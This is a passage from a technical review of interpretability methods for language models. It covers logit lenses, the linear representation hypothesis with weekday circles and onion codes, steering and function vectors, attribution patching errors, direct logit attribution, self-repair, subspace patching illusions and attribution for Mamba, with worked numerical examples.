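Wang and Reid got a different result for the fourth layer. On ordinary chat responses, the logit lens gave the next token its highest probability there rather than its lowest. The difference may come from the arithmetic prompts or from how the two programs handled the vectors. Until someone runs both programs on the same prompts, we can't safely assume either that the logit lens works at that layer or that it fails.

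Lu and colleagues also looked for step-by-step reasoning, in which the intermediate result of a sum would become prominent before the final one. They found little sign of it, even at the layers where each lens worked best, but they don't claim to have ruled it out. Huginn answered only 19% of the questions correctly, so it may have done little reasoning that the lenses could detect.

### Measuring how far a lens reaches

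The punctuation in Ouro and the false trend in Huginn both came from using a lens beyond its reach. A user can measure the reach beforehand with a concept that is known to be there:

1. Choose questions with a known intermediate step, as for any test of a J-lens. The boot riddle is one.
2. Confirm that the concept is present at both the source and the target, using something other than the lens under test. A lens with a closer target will do, as will a swap that changes the answer.
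3. Carry the source vector to the target with the average derivative, and compare the concept's rank with the ranks of control words, such as other countries.
4. Repeat this at growing distances and across every boundary between loops. The reach is the longest distance at which the concept still clearly beats the controls.

Testing several concepts is better than testing one, since the reach may differ between them. Once the reach is known, the user can place targets so that every layer is within reach of one, and compare only layers that are equally far from their targets. Checking that the concept is present at the source matters most for interpreting a failure. If the concept is present at both ends but the lens doesn't carry it across, the problem is in the lens. Without checking the source, the user can't rule out that the model never represented the concept there.

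## Are concepts stored as straight directions?

Linear probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders all rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models store concepts as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 447 new papers that used the term in 2025, up from 2 in 2022. The largest group of papers they classified uses the hypothesis only to justify a linear tool. They argue that whether the hypothesis holds depends on the concept, layer, model and set of texts.

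### Reading, changing and combining

The hypothesis bundles three claims:

- Reading: a linear probe, $w^\top h + b$ with fixed $w$ and $b$, tracks the concept in the activation $h$.
- Changing: replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ changes the concept in the model's later behaviour, by an amount that grows with $\alpha$.
- Combining: when two concepts are present, their vectors add up, so adding two steering vectors gives the sum of their effects.

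A probe requires only the first claim to be true, and a single steering vector requires only the second. Sparse autoencoders and combinations of steering vectors require the third. Lee and colleagues found that papers often treat the first two claims as one, although either can be true without the other.

Researchers can sometimes read a concept from a model's activations without being able to change it in the same way, as with time of day. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "It was 9 pm on Monday". The activations for the seven days form a ring, and late hours shift them slightly towards the next day, so their position on the ring carries some information about the time. But moving the activation along the ring, up to halfway to a neighbouring day, changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Adding a vector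 of the same length that pointed out of the ring's plane changed it by one to two hours.

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) studied small recurrent networks in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. A linear probe could not read the tokens a network remembered, but adding a suitable vector could replace one token with another. The network's memory was roughly a sum of token vectors, so the tokens also combined by addition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) draws a similar theoretical distinction between features that a model represents linearly and features that it can access linearly.

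Combining vectors can also fail when the other two assumptions hold. Suppose a later layer caps a model's refusal score at 3, and two vectors each raise the score from 0 to 2 on their own. Together they raise it to 3 instead of 4. In Mamba, steering the memory and the stream together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects.

A probe's result also depends on how the researcher defines the concept. Lee and colleagues recount a study of a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time, which looked like evidence that the model encoded the colors nonlinearly. When researchers labeled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead, accuracy reached 99%.

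### The argument from architecture

In February 2026, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argued that the design of a transformer makes linear structure necessary. They start from four premises:

1. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream.
2. The part of attention that copies content between tokens (the OV circuit) and the unembedding are linear maps of the stream.
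3. The model uses the same weights at every position and for every text.
4. The scores for the next token are a linear function of the last vector.

They then define a "communicable" feature as one that occurs in several contexts and whose value a linear map can recover. For such a feature, there is a vector $w$ for which $w^\top h$ is the same in every context where the feature has the same value. The values of $h$ in two such contexts can therefore differ only in directions perpendicular to $w$. This means the linear map recovers the feature from the same subspace in every context.

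This conclusion nearly follows from the definition, which assumes that a linear map can recover the feature. The theorem doesn't show that models read all their features this way, and some parts of a transformer are not linear. MLPs apply a nonlinear function to the stream, and attention selects tokens by multiplying pairs of vectors. Saurez and colleagues accept that features used for that selection may not have the same structure.

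Their experiment provides better support. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced the unembedding with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. With other random seeds, the model arranged the numbers in circles, and the linear probe succeeded in those runs and no others. A nonlinear output layer evidently allows nonlinear codes, but this is weak evidence about middle layers, which feed MLPs as well as the output. According to Lee and colleagues, the main theoretical results apply only to the last layer, yet most experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and nobody has explained why.

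Several architectures described earlier do not satisfy the premises. Original post-norm models rescale the stream at every layer, and attention residuals replace the running total with weighted blends, so neither satisfies the first premise. Hyper-connections satisfy it only if one treats all the streams as one long vector and holds the mixing maps fixed. Gated recurrent networks partly overwrite their state instead of adding to it. Taken literally, the fourth premise also excludes GPT-2 and Llama because both normalise the last vector before the unembedding, although Saurez and colleagues list them as satisfying it. This violation is minor, since one can hold the normalisation fixed for a given input.

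A model that meets the premises may still lack a usable direction for a given concept. Saurez and colleagues took the activation for a class name, such as "France", as the direction for that class, and used it to classify descriptions that left out the name. With the best attention head for each task, this method was right 83% of the time for five countries in Llama 3 8B and 38% in GPT-2 small. For six emotions, GPT-2 small scored 17%, no better than guessing. Training data may also matter. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that a linear map can turn a country into its capital but not a company into its chief executive, apparently because countries and their capitals appear together more often in training text.

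### Seven days on a circle

Days of the week and months of the year are the best-known exceptions to one direction per concept. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped the dictionary directions of sparse autoencoders by similarity and plotted the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations from one group formed a circle with the days of the week in order, and those from another did the same for the months. They count a feature as truly multi-dimensional only if it can't be split into independent parts (as a location can be split into latitude and longitude) or into parts that never occur together.

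To see what a single direction misses, put the seven days at the corners of a regular heptagon of radius 1, with Monday at angle zero. A day that comes $k$ days after Monday has the projection $\cos(2\pi k/7)$ on the direction through Monday:

| Day | Along the Monday direction | Perpendicular to it |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
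| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Tuesday and Sunday have the same projection onto the Monday direction, as do Wednesday and Saturday, and Thursday and Friday, so the direction doesn't distinguish the days within each pair. It can still detect Monday, because only Monday's projection is above 0.8. A probe with one such direction for each day would classify all seven perfectly, so a linear probe's perfect accuracy doesn't rule out that the days are arranged in a circle.

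Steering by a fixed vector works poorly on the circle. The vector from Monday to Tuesday is $(-0.38, 0.78)$. If it represented "next day", adding it to Thursday would give Friday. Instead it gives $(-1.28, 1.22)$, which is still closer to Thursday than to any other day and nearly twice as far from Friday as Thursday was. Researchers usually make a steering vector by averaging such steps, but the steps between all seven pairs of consecutive days go once round the heptagon and add up to zero, so their average is also zero.

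Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circles. They asked 49 questions about days, such as "What day is two days from Monday?", and 144 similar questions about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the day questions and 125 of the month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers then moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle's subspace to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as expected from guessing.

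### Replies to the weekday circle

Chris Olah replied in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that a representation is linear if features combine by addition and scaling a feature's vector changes its intensity, and that linearity was never mainly about having one dimension. A circle can meet this definition if moving outwards makes the feature stronger and moving around the circle changes its meaning. Engels and colleagues agree that their features are linear in the sense of lying in a small flat subspace. On this reading, the circles are a problem only for tools that assume one direction per concept.

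A model may also represent concepts in a circle without using that circle to calculate. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition to work out which month is six months after August. It computes 6 + 8 = 14 at layer 18 and converts 14 into February in later layers. When they copied the intermediate result into a plain addition prompt, the model produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never a month. A circular probe for the answer month didn't work reliably until layers 22–25. These findings are compatible with the earlier interventions, because changing the day in the question changes one of the numbers being added. Llama still represents the sum with circular features, but their periods are 2, 5 and 10 rather than 7 or 12.

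Gupta and colleagues questioned whether the space between the days means anything. They drew a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days and moved along it in equal steps at layer 2. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. At layer 28, the change was much smoother, so an experiment near the output can make a discrete code look continuous. When a prompt left it unclear which of two days was meant, the activations moved straight from one day towards the centre, not round the curve towards the other day.

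They also took about 50,000 web excerpts ending in a weekday. Activations for the same day were widely scattered, mostly because the preceding text shifted all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted that shift, seven clusters remained. They caution that scores for the weekday words explain part of the staircase, and that weekdays, being discrete, are more likely to show this pattern than concepts such as colours. Their results suggest that each day has one direction, with length showing confidence. That would fit Olah's definition and would make the points between days poor targets for steering.

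### Codes that use length instead of direction

The networks that Csordás and colleagues studied are a harder case because they break the scaling condition. They were gated recurrent units (GRUs), recurrent networks that keep one vector as memory. Each had to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and repeat them. The smallest networks stored a given token along the same direction wherever it appeared in the sequence, and used the vector's length to mark the token's position. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation.

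Suppose the first token has length 1 and the second has length 0.4, and the tokens are $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0, 1)$. The four possible sequences give

$$aa = (1.4, 0), \quad ab = (1, 0.4), \quad ba = (0.4, 1), \quad bb = (0, 1.4)$$

All four points lie on one line. From one end to the other, the second token is $a$, $b$, $a$, $b$, so no straight boundary separates the $a$'s from the $b$'s. The network solves this by outputting the token with the largest share, subtracting that token from its memory, and then reading the next one.

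The table gives accuracies for networks of different sizes. A linear swap replaces one token by changing a subspace assigned to its position. An onion swap adds the difference between two token vectors, scaled for the position. The onion probe removes one token at a time.

| Entries in memory | Linear swap | Onion swap | Linear probe | Nonlinear (MLP) probe | Onion probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
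| 48 | 0% | 83% | 1% | 2% | 92% |
| 64 | 0% | 87% | 1% | 4% | 97% |
| 128 | 1% | 89% | 31% | 55% | 100% |
| 256 | 18% | 91% | 89% | 98% | 100% |
| 512 | 91% | 95% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 94% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

In the two smallest networks, both the linear probe and the ordinary nonlinear probe failed, even though the networks contained the information. In the network with 256 entries, a linear probe worked but a linear swap mostly didn't, because the network stored tokens in pairs. Swapping whole pairs worked 97% of the time. The onion swap succeeded even in the largest networks, which have a separate subspace for each position. A successful intervention therefore doesn't prove that the network uses the encoding on which the intervention was based.

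The code depended on more than the network's size. When the network no longer received its own previous outputs during recall, and so could not remove tokens from its stored state as it produced them, a linear probe on the 64-entry version reached 89% accuracy.

It isn't clear how much this matters for language models. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn such codes, because transformers also pack many features into a limited space, but they didn't test this. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) points out that the hypothesis was formulated for random sequences, whereas real words follow strong patterns of sound and frequency. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) proposes, as a working hypothesis, that a vector's length has a role of its own in transformers normalised with LayerNorm,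 and may encode a word's depth in the sentence structure. Normalisation before each layer removes the vector's overall length but keeps the relative sizes of its parts, so it wouldn't rule out an onion code.

### Function vectors and task vectors on 36 models

Function vectors and task vectors are meant to carry a whole task, such as giving the capital of a country, that a language model can pick up from a few examples in its prompt. To make a function vector, researchers average the output of each selected attention head over many prompts with examples, then sum the averages. They add this vector to the residual stream on a prompt without examples. A task vector is a complete activation from a prompt with examples, and researchers use it to replace the activation at the same layer on a prompt without examples.

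Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors on 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and task vectors on most of them. The 11 tasks included antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation. The table shows the share of model–task pairs in which the vector recovered at least a given fraction of the model's accuracy with five examples in the prompt.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
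|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are generous because they use the best layer for every pair. Even after searching over layers, strengths and numbers of heads, function vectors recovered less than half of the five-example accuracy in about a quarter of cases.

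Da Silva and colleagues found no pattern linking the failures to a model's number of layers or heads, vocabulary size, type of attention or the other properties they compared. However, task vectors worked reasonably well on all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Further training to follow instructions improved function vectors on average but made task vectors worse.

A method can fail to find a direction that the model does have. Function vectors rely on a few attention heads carrying the task, and in the original work on GPT-J, using more than ten heads helped little. In Mistral v0.3 7B, the vector for capitals was useless with fewer than 128 heads, an eighth of the total, and kept improving up to 512. Someone using the default of 2 or 16 heads might have concluded that the model had no such direction.

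### When steering fails or reverses

Steering vectors for behaviours, like those tested on Mamba, are usually average differences between contrasting answers. Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that how well steering works depends mostly on the dataset and less on the model. This suggests that a behaviour that resists steering in one model will probably resist it in others. Results for function and task vectors vary much more between models, so the finding may not extend to other kinds of vector.

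A steering vector can raise a score on average while lowering it on many prompts. If it raises the score by 2 on 70 prompts and lowers it by 1 on 30 others, the mean effect is +1.1. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of writing the prompts used to build vectors. All seven had a positive effect overall, but the effect varied widely and was often the opposite of what was intended on individual samples. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) recounts earlier findings that some concepts are "anti-steerable", meaning that their vectors generally produce the opposite of the intended effect.

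Two measurements on the training activations help to predict trouble. One is directional agreement, the average cosine between each individual difference $d_i$ and the steering vector $v$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{d_i^\top v}{\|d_i\|\,\|v\|}$$

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that higher agreement is associated with larger effects and fewer samples where the effect is reversed, and that inconsistent direction harms steering more than inconsistent length. The other measurement is how well the two sets of activations separate. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that simple measures of separation correlate with steering success across model families, even after controlling for major confounders. Both measurements take little compute and can be made before any steering, but a correlation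 across datasets can't guarantee the result for one concept.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorted failed prompts into types. In the most common type, which made up 30–90% of failures depending on the family of concepts being steered, the prompt's activation pointed away from the steering direction. The paper takes this to mean that the model doesn't encode the concept for that prompt. But the model might instead encode the concept along a curve. On the heptagon, for example, Thursday points away from Monday even though the model has stored the day. In another 10–27% of failures, the activation was in a region where small changes have large, erratic effects. A further 10–35% looked like successes, except that the right word ranked second to fifth, so a score that counts only the top word understates the vector's effect.

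### Four checks on a direction

Comparing a linear probe with a nonlinear one tests whether a concept can be read linearly. The probes need similar capacity, because otherwise the nonlinear one may score higher just by being able to fit more. For an activation with 4,096 entries and seven classes, a linear probe has 28,679 adjustable numbers, and a network with one hidden layer of seven units has 28,735. Both should use the same training texts and score equally badly on shuffled labels. If the nonlinear probe does clearly better on new texts, that counts against a linear reading, unless changing the labels lets the linear probe do as well, as it did for Othello. If both fail, the information may still be present, as it was in the GRUs. If both succeed, the concept is readable, but the model may not use it.

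A dose–response curve tests the claim that adding a concept's vector changes the model's behavior. The user adds the vector at a range of positive and negative strengths and plots the difference in score between the wanted and unwanted answers for each prompt. If the vector is usable, the curve rises steadily through zero on most prompts. A flat curve, a reversed curve on a large share of prompts, or a sudden jump followed by a plateau counts against it. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) found such a jump when varying one method's scaling factor, which worked like an on/off switch. Levelling off at high strengths is less worrying. The plot should also include a measure of general performance, because *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) warns that too strong a vector can damage it.

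The curve is also a better basis for comparing models than the effect at one strength. Suppose a vector's effect rises by 2 per unit of strength in model A and by 1 in model B, and stops rising at 4 in both. At strength 1, A responds twice as much as B, but at strength 4 they respond equally. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) found that the effect isn't proportional to strength, so it recommends comparing how much strength each model needs for the same effect. In this example, B needs twice as much strength as A for any effect up to 4.

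Adding random vectors of equal length at the same layer and positions shows how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model at all. In the time-of-day experiment, a random vector changed the predicted hour by less than 0.03 hours, while the vector built from early and late times changed it by one to two hours. If a steering vector's effect falls within the range of several random ones, that counts against the steering vector. Having a larger effect than random vectors is a weak test, however, because in a space with thousands of dimensions they are nearly perpendicular to every direction the model uses. A vector for an unrelated concept is a stricter control. Gupta and colleagues found that phrases such as "very rainy" shifted the weekday activations about as far round the ring as times of day did, which weakened the case that the shift encoded time.

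The combining claim appears to be the least tested of the three, though the test is simple. Let $E(v)$ be the change in a chosen score when the user adds $v$. For two vectors $a$ and $b$, the quantity to measure is

$$E(a+b) - E(a) - E(b)$$

If $a$ raises the score by 2, $b$ raises it by 1 and the two together raise it by 2.1, the result is −0.9. A value clearly different from zero across prompts counts against using the vectors together, and against any explanation that treats the activation's effect as a sum of separate features. It doesn't rule out using either vector alone. The score should be a logit or a difference between logits, because probabilities can't exceed 1 and would fail the test for that reason alone. The test also needs to use vectors at the strengths the user plans to apply, because almost any smooth function looks linear over a short enough distance. Very weak vectors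 will pass both this test and the dose–response test however the model encodes concepts.

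## Do gradients and activation patches measure a component's real effect?

Activation patching, attribution patching and direct logit attribution all estimate how much a component contributes to an answer, but they often disagree about the same component. Even an exact patch can mislead, because other parts of the model may change their outputs in response.

### Gradients as an estimate of patching

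Let $M$ be a score taken from the output, such as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. A component has activation $a$ on the original prompt and $a'$ on a contrasting prompt. Activation patching measures

$$\Delta = M(a') - M(a)$$

For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, far too many to patch one at a time. Attribution patching uses a first-order estimate instead:

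$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M(a)\cdot(a'-a)$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every component at once. It is exact if the score changes linearly between $a$ and $a'$, but can be far off otherwise.

The sigmoid function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, shows how far a gradient estimate can be from a patch's true effect. At an input of 6, its value is 0.998 and its slope is about 0.0025. A patch of −12 moves the input to −6, where the value is 0.002, so the true change is about −0.995. The gradient estimate is 0.0025 × −12, or about −0.03. It is too small because the function is saturated (nearly flat) at 6, so the slope there barely reflects the steep drop at lower inputs.

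Attention can saturate in this way. An attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, compares a query with each token's key and turns the results into weights that sum to 1. Kramár and colleagues point out that if only one key changes, that token's weight is a sigmoid of the match between its key and the query. So when a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, attribution patching may rank that token's key as unimportant, even though replacing the key would completely redirect the head's attention.

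To fix this, Kramár and colleagues recomputed the attention weights exactly after replacing each query or key, and used gradients only for the steps that follow. This takes less compute than two extra forward runs. They also addressed components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the score by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through later layers, for a total of 0.05. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 5% too large, the estimated total falls to 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value. To make such cancellation less likely, they blocked the gradient through one layer at a time and averaged the sizes of the resulting estimates. On Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, the two fixes together recovered important components that plain attribution patching had missed. They warned that other architectures might behave differently.

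### How large the errors are on newer models

In *When Attribution Patching Lies* (June 2026), Zhang and Wang measured the error on five model families and traced most of it to the layers after the patched component. For MLP neurons, the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based on the neuron's own curvature made the estimates much worse. The earlier result on attention is consistent with this, because queries and keys feed straight into the softmax, so recomputing that one step removes a large local error.

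Their own correction uses the second derivatives of the whole network. With $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ at $a$, it is

$$\hat\Delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

For large patches, they divide the path from $a$ to $a'$ into several steps and correct each step. On the sigmoid example, a single correction gives about −0.21, and five steps give −0.99.

The table shows some of their results. The error is the average over the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the names task, a model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". In the number task, it has to continue with a number larger than a number given in the prompt.

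| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18% | 12% | 3% |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22% | 47% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, numbers | 20% | 8% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53% | 51% | 49% |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 61% | 57% | 57% |

Across all 14 combinations of model and task, the error of plain attribution patching ranged from 7% to 69%. A user can't assume that an error measured on one task applies to another, even within one model.

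The results on the factual tasks are puzzling. If the score changes smoothly along the path, enough steps must recover the exact effect, yet five steps left errors of 32–64% on every task. Integrated gradients, which averages the slope at points along the path, left almost the same errors with ten points on the three smaller models. Either the score changes sharply between those points, or the estimate and the exact patch differ in some other way.

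Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate, and flag estimates that score above 0.3 as unreliable. On GPT-2, one head known to detect repeated words ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching. Its score was 1.3, and the correction moved it up to 12th. On Pythia 410M, 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half were flagged, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. The score is therefore better for deciding which components to patch exactly than for rejecting estimates.

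### Contributions that later layers erase

Direct logit attribution needs no contrasting prompt. In Chen and colleagues' version, a component with output $c$ contributes

$$\frac{1}{s}\;c\cdot\big(\gamma\odot(u_t-\bar u)\big)$$

where $u_t$ is the answer's vector in the unembedding and $\bar u$ is the average over the vocabulary. Subtracting the average removes any push that raises every word equally, since this doesn't change the probabilities. The gains $\gamma$ and the divisor $s$ come from the final normalisation, and the method holds $s$ fixed.

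The formula counts what a component wrote even if a later layer removed it. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes such a case in GELU-4L, a four-layer transformer. The output of one first-layer head stayed almost intact in the residual stream until the third layer, where six of the eight heads removed about 91% of it by writing its negative. When the researchers removed this output from the six heads' input, most of the erasure stopped, so the heads were evidently responding to it.

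If the first head adds 3 to an answer's score and the later heads subtract 2.7, direct logit attribution shows large contributions in both directions, though the net effect is 0.3. The contributions still add up to the correct total, so checking the sum can't reveal the cancellation.

Janiak and colleagues wrote four prompts whose correct next word matched the direction in which the first head writes. For "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the head appeared to favour "bottom" over "top". When they replaced the head's input with activations from unrelated texts, its apparent contribution stayed the same, while other high-scoring heads lost much of theirs under the same change. The first head was writing roughly the same thing whatever the text, so its score couldn't have come from using the prompt to find the answer.

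Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2, where their method for tracing contributions backwards credited first-layer components on every prompt. Components in layers 2–6 that earlier patching experiments had identified as important appeared among the main contributors 30–70 percentage points less often on matched prompts without the names task than on prompts with it, while first-layer components hardly changed. A fixed contribution like the first layer's works like a constant added to the score, so it is worth comparing a prompt with a matched control before naming any component as part of a mechanism.

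### When other components compensate

Removing (ablating) or patching a component can also change how other components behave. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which ablating one attention layer causes another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random components during training and might be expected to encourage backups. The study also found late MLP layers that lower the score of the most likely word. If an ablation reduces that score, these layers may lower it less, which hides part of the ablation's effect.

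The final normalisation can partly compensate for a removed component, even without a backup component. Suppose the vector entering it is $(4, 4)$, the first entry sets the answer's score, and one head wrote 3 of that 4. RMSNorm's divisor is 4, so the answer scores 1 and the head's share is 0.75. Without the head, the vector is $(1, 4)$, the divisor falls to 2.92 and the answer scores 0.34. The score drops by 0.66 rather than 0.75 because the remaining vector is divided by a smaller number. Direct logit attribution misses this because it keeps the divisor fixed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the same mechanism with LayerNorm, on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. On average, across many layers, the change in scale offset around 30% of that effect.

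Self-repair makes single-component results hard to interpret. If two heads can each supply an answer and the second acts only when the first is missing, ablating either one changes nothing, but ablating both removes the answer. A result of zero therefore shows that the model can do without that component on that prompt, even if the component normally contributes. Attribution patching has the same problem because it estimates the same quantity, and it may also miss a backup that only a large change would activate.

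Direct logit attribution and activation patching can disagree without either being wrong, because the first measures what a component contributed in the normal run and the second measures what happens when someone changes it. A large contribution with a small patching effect could come from erasure, where later components remove the output during the normal run, or from self-repair, where later components compensate only once the component is changed. To distinguish them, the user can track the component's output through the residual stream in the normal run, then ablate the component and see which later contributions change.

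### Patching part of an activation

Researchers often want to locate a concept more precisely than a whole component, so they patch a single direction. If $a$ and $b$ are the activations on two prompts and $v$ is a vector of length 1, the patch changes $b$ to

$$b + (v^\top a - v^\top b)\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how such a patch can produce the expected answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first differs between the prompts, but no later layer reads it. The second can change the answer, but it is zero on both prompts. The activations are $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (-1, 0)$. Replacing the whole of $b$ with $a$ leaves the second entry at zero, so the answer stays the same. But patching along the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$ gives

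$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt2\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second entry is now 1, a value it had on neither prompt, and the answer changes. The patch has used the signal in an entry that no later layer reads to activate a dormant entry.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case of the illusion in GPT-2 on the names task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it produces the wanted answer. It found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of a name, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They expect such directions in many MLP layers, because a layer's output matrix maps a large share of the directions among its neurons to zero. They also found a direction in the residual stream that further experiments confirmed, and argued that patches to the stream are less prone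 to the illusion.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disputed this account in a 2024 reply. They argued that even good explanations can count as illusions under the original paper's definition, and that the observed cases came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

Tanyel and Ayvaz later gave a simpler way to judge these results in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026). They proved that if an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to first order, to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In the two-entry example, patching along the diagonal raises the second entry by 1 and patching along the perpendicular direction $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$ lowers it by 1, so the full patch leaves it unchanged.

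DAS often finds parts like these. For film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching one trained direction of the last vector moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire prompt. Across six small models, this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. The usual DAS objective keeps rewarding a larger effect, so it favours directions that overshoot. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained for the effect of replacing the prompt instead, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models, which gives some support to the view that training causes the overshoot. Still, a direction that changes the answer more than its whole activation does is not better evidence of where the model stores a concept.

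### Repairing an attribution method for Mamba

The same question arises for input tokens, where attribution methods estimate how much of the output is due to each word. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it backwards through each layer in shares, called relevance. Its central rule, conservation, requires the total relevance entering a layer to equal the total leaving it. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) used this rule to find out why a standard method failed on Mamba.

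They began with the gradient multiplied by the input, a basic form of LRP, and worked out the total relevance before and after each part of the architecture. Three parts broke the rule:

- SiLU, an activation function that multiplies $x$ by $\sigma(x)$. At $x = 1$ the output is 0.73, but the slope times the input is 0.93.
- The recurrent memory, because Mamba computes the settings for keeping, writing and reading information from the input itself. The gradient counts the input both as content and as a cause of those settings.
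- The gate, which multiplies two signals that both depend on the input. If the signals are $2x$ and $3x$, the output at $x = 1$ is 6, but the slope times the input is 12.

The repairs change only the backward pass, so the model's predictions stay the same. They treat $\sigma(x)$ and the memory's settings as constants, and treat half of the gate's output as a constant so that the relevance no longer doubles.

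Rezaei Jafari and colleagues then tested the repaired method against the original in two ways. First, they compared the output score with the sum of the relevance for each example. The sum was far from the score with the original method and close to it with the repaired one, with bias terms accounting for the remaining gap. Second, they removed words from texts, starting with either the most or the least relevant, and measured the difference between the two effects on the output, where a higher difference means a more faithful attribution. For medical biographies with Mamba 2.8B, the original method scored −1.43, worse than a random ranking at −0.04, and the repaired method scored 7.08.

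On film reviews, the full method scored 1.98. Leaving out one repair at a time lowered the score to 1.94 without the SiLU repair and 1.72 without the gate repair. The score fell the most, to 0.58, without the memory repair, which corrects for the part specific to the new architecture.

The second test was necessary because conservation alone is easy to satisfy. A method that gave every word an equal share of the score would conserve it perfectly, whether or not the model was trained. This work is strong because a failed sum pointed to particular parts of the architecture, and repairing them improved a measure that didn't depend on the sum. Other architectures with multiplicative gates can use the same rules.

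### Gradients when a model chooses between experts

A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative MLPs in a layer, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. The layer's output is

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{selected}} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where $E_i$ is an expert and $g_i$ is its weight. Gradients pass through the selected experts and their weights, but not through the selection, which stays the same under a small enough change and then switches abruptly.

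Suppose the router selects one expert and always gives it a weight of 1. Expert A has a router score of 1.0 and would add 2 to the answer's score, and expert B has a router score of 0.9 and would subtract 1. A patch that lowers A's router score by 0.2 makes the router select B instead, which changes the answer's score by −3. The gradient estimate for this route is zero, and the second derivative is also zero, so the second-order correction adds nothing. Dividing the path into more steps doesn't help, because the slope is zero on both sides of the switch. If the patch also had a small, smooth effect, the reliability score would be low and the error would go unflagged.

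How often this happens in practice is an open question. Zhang and Wang's error bounds assume a smooth path, and both their study and a later one with Minxing Zheng tested only dense models, in which every token uses the same MLPs. Their error figures therefore can't be applied to a mixture of experts.

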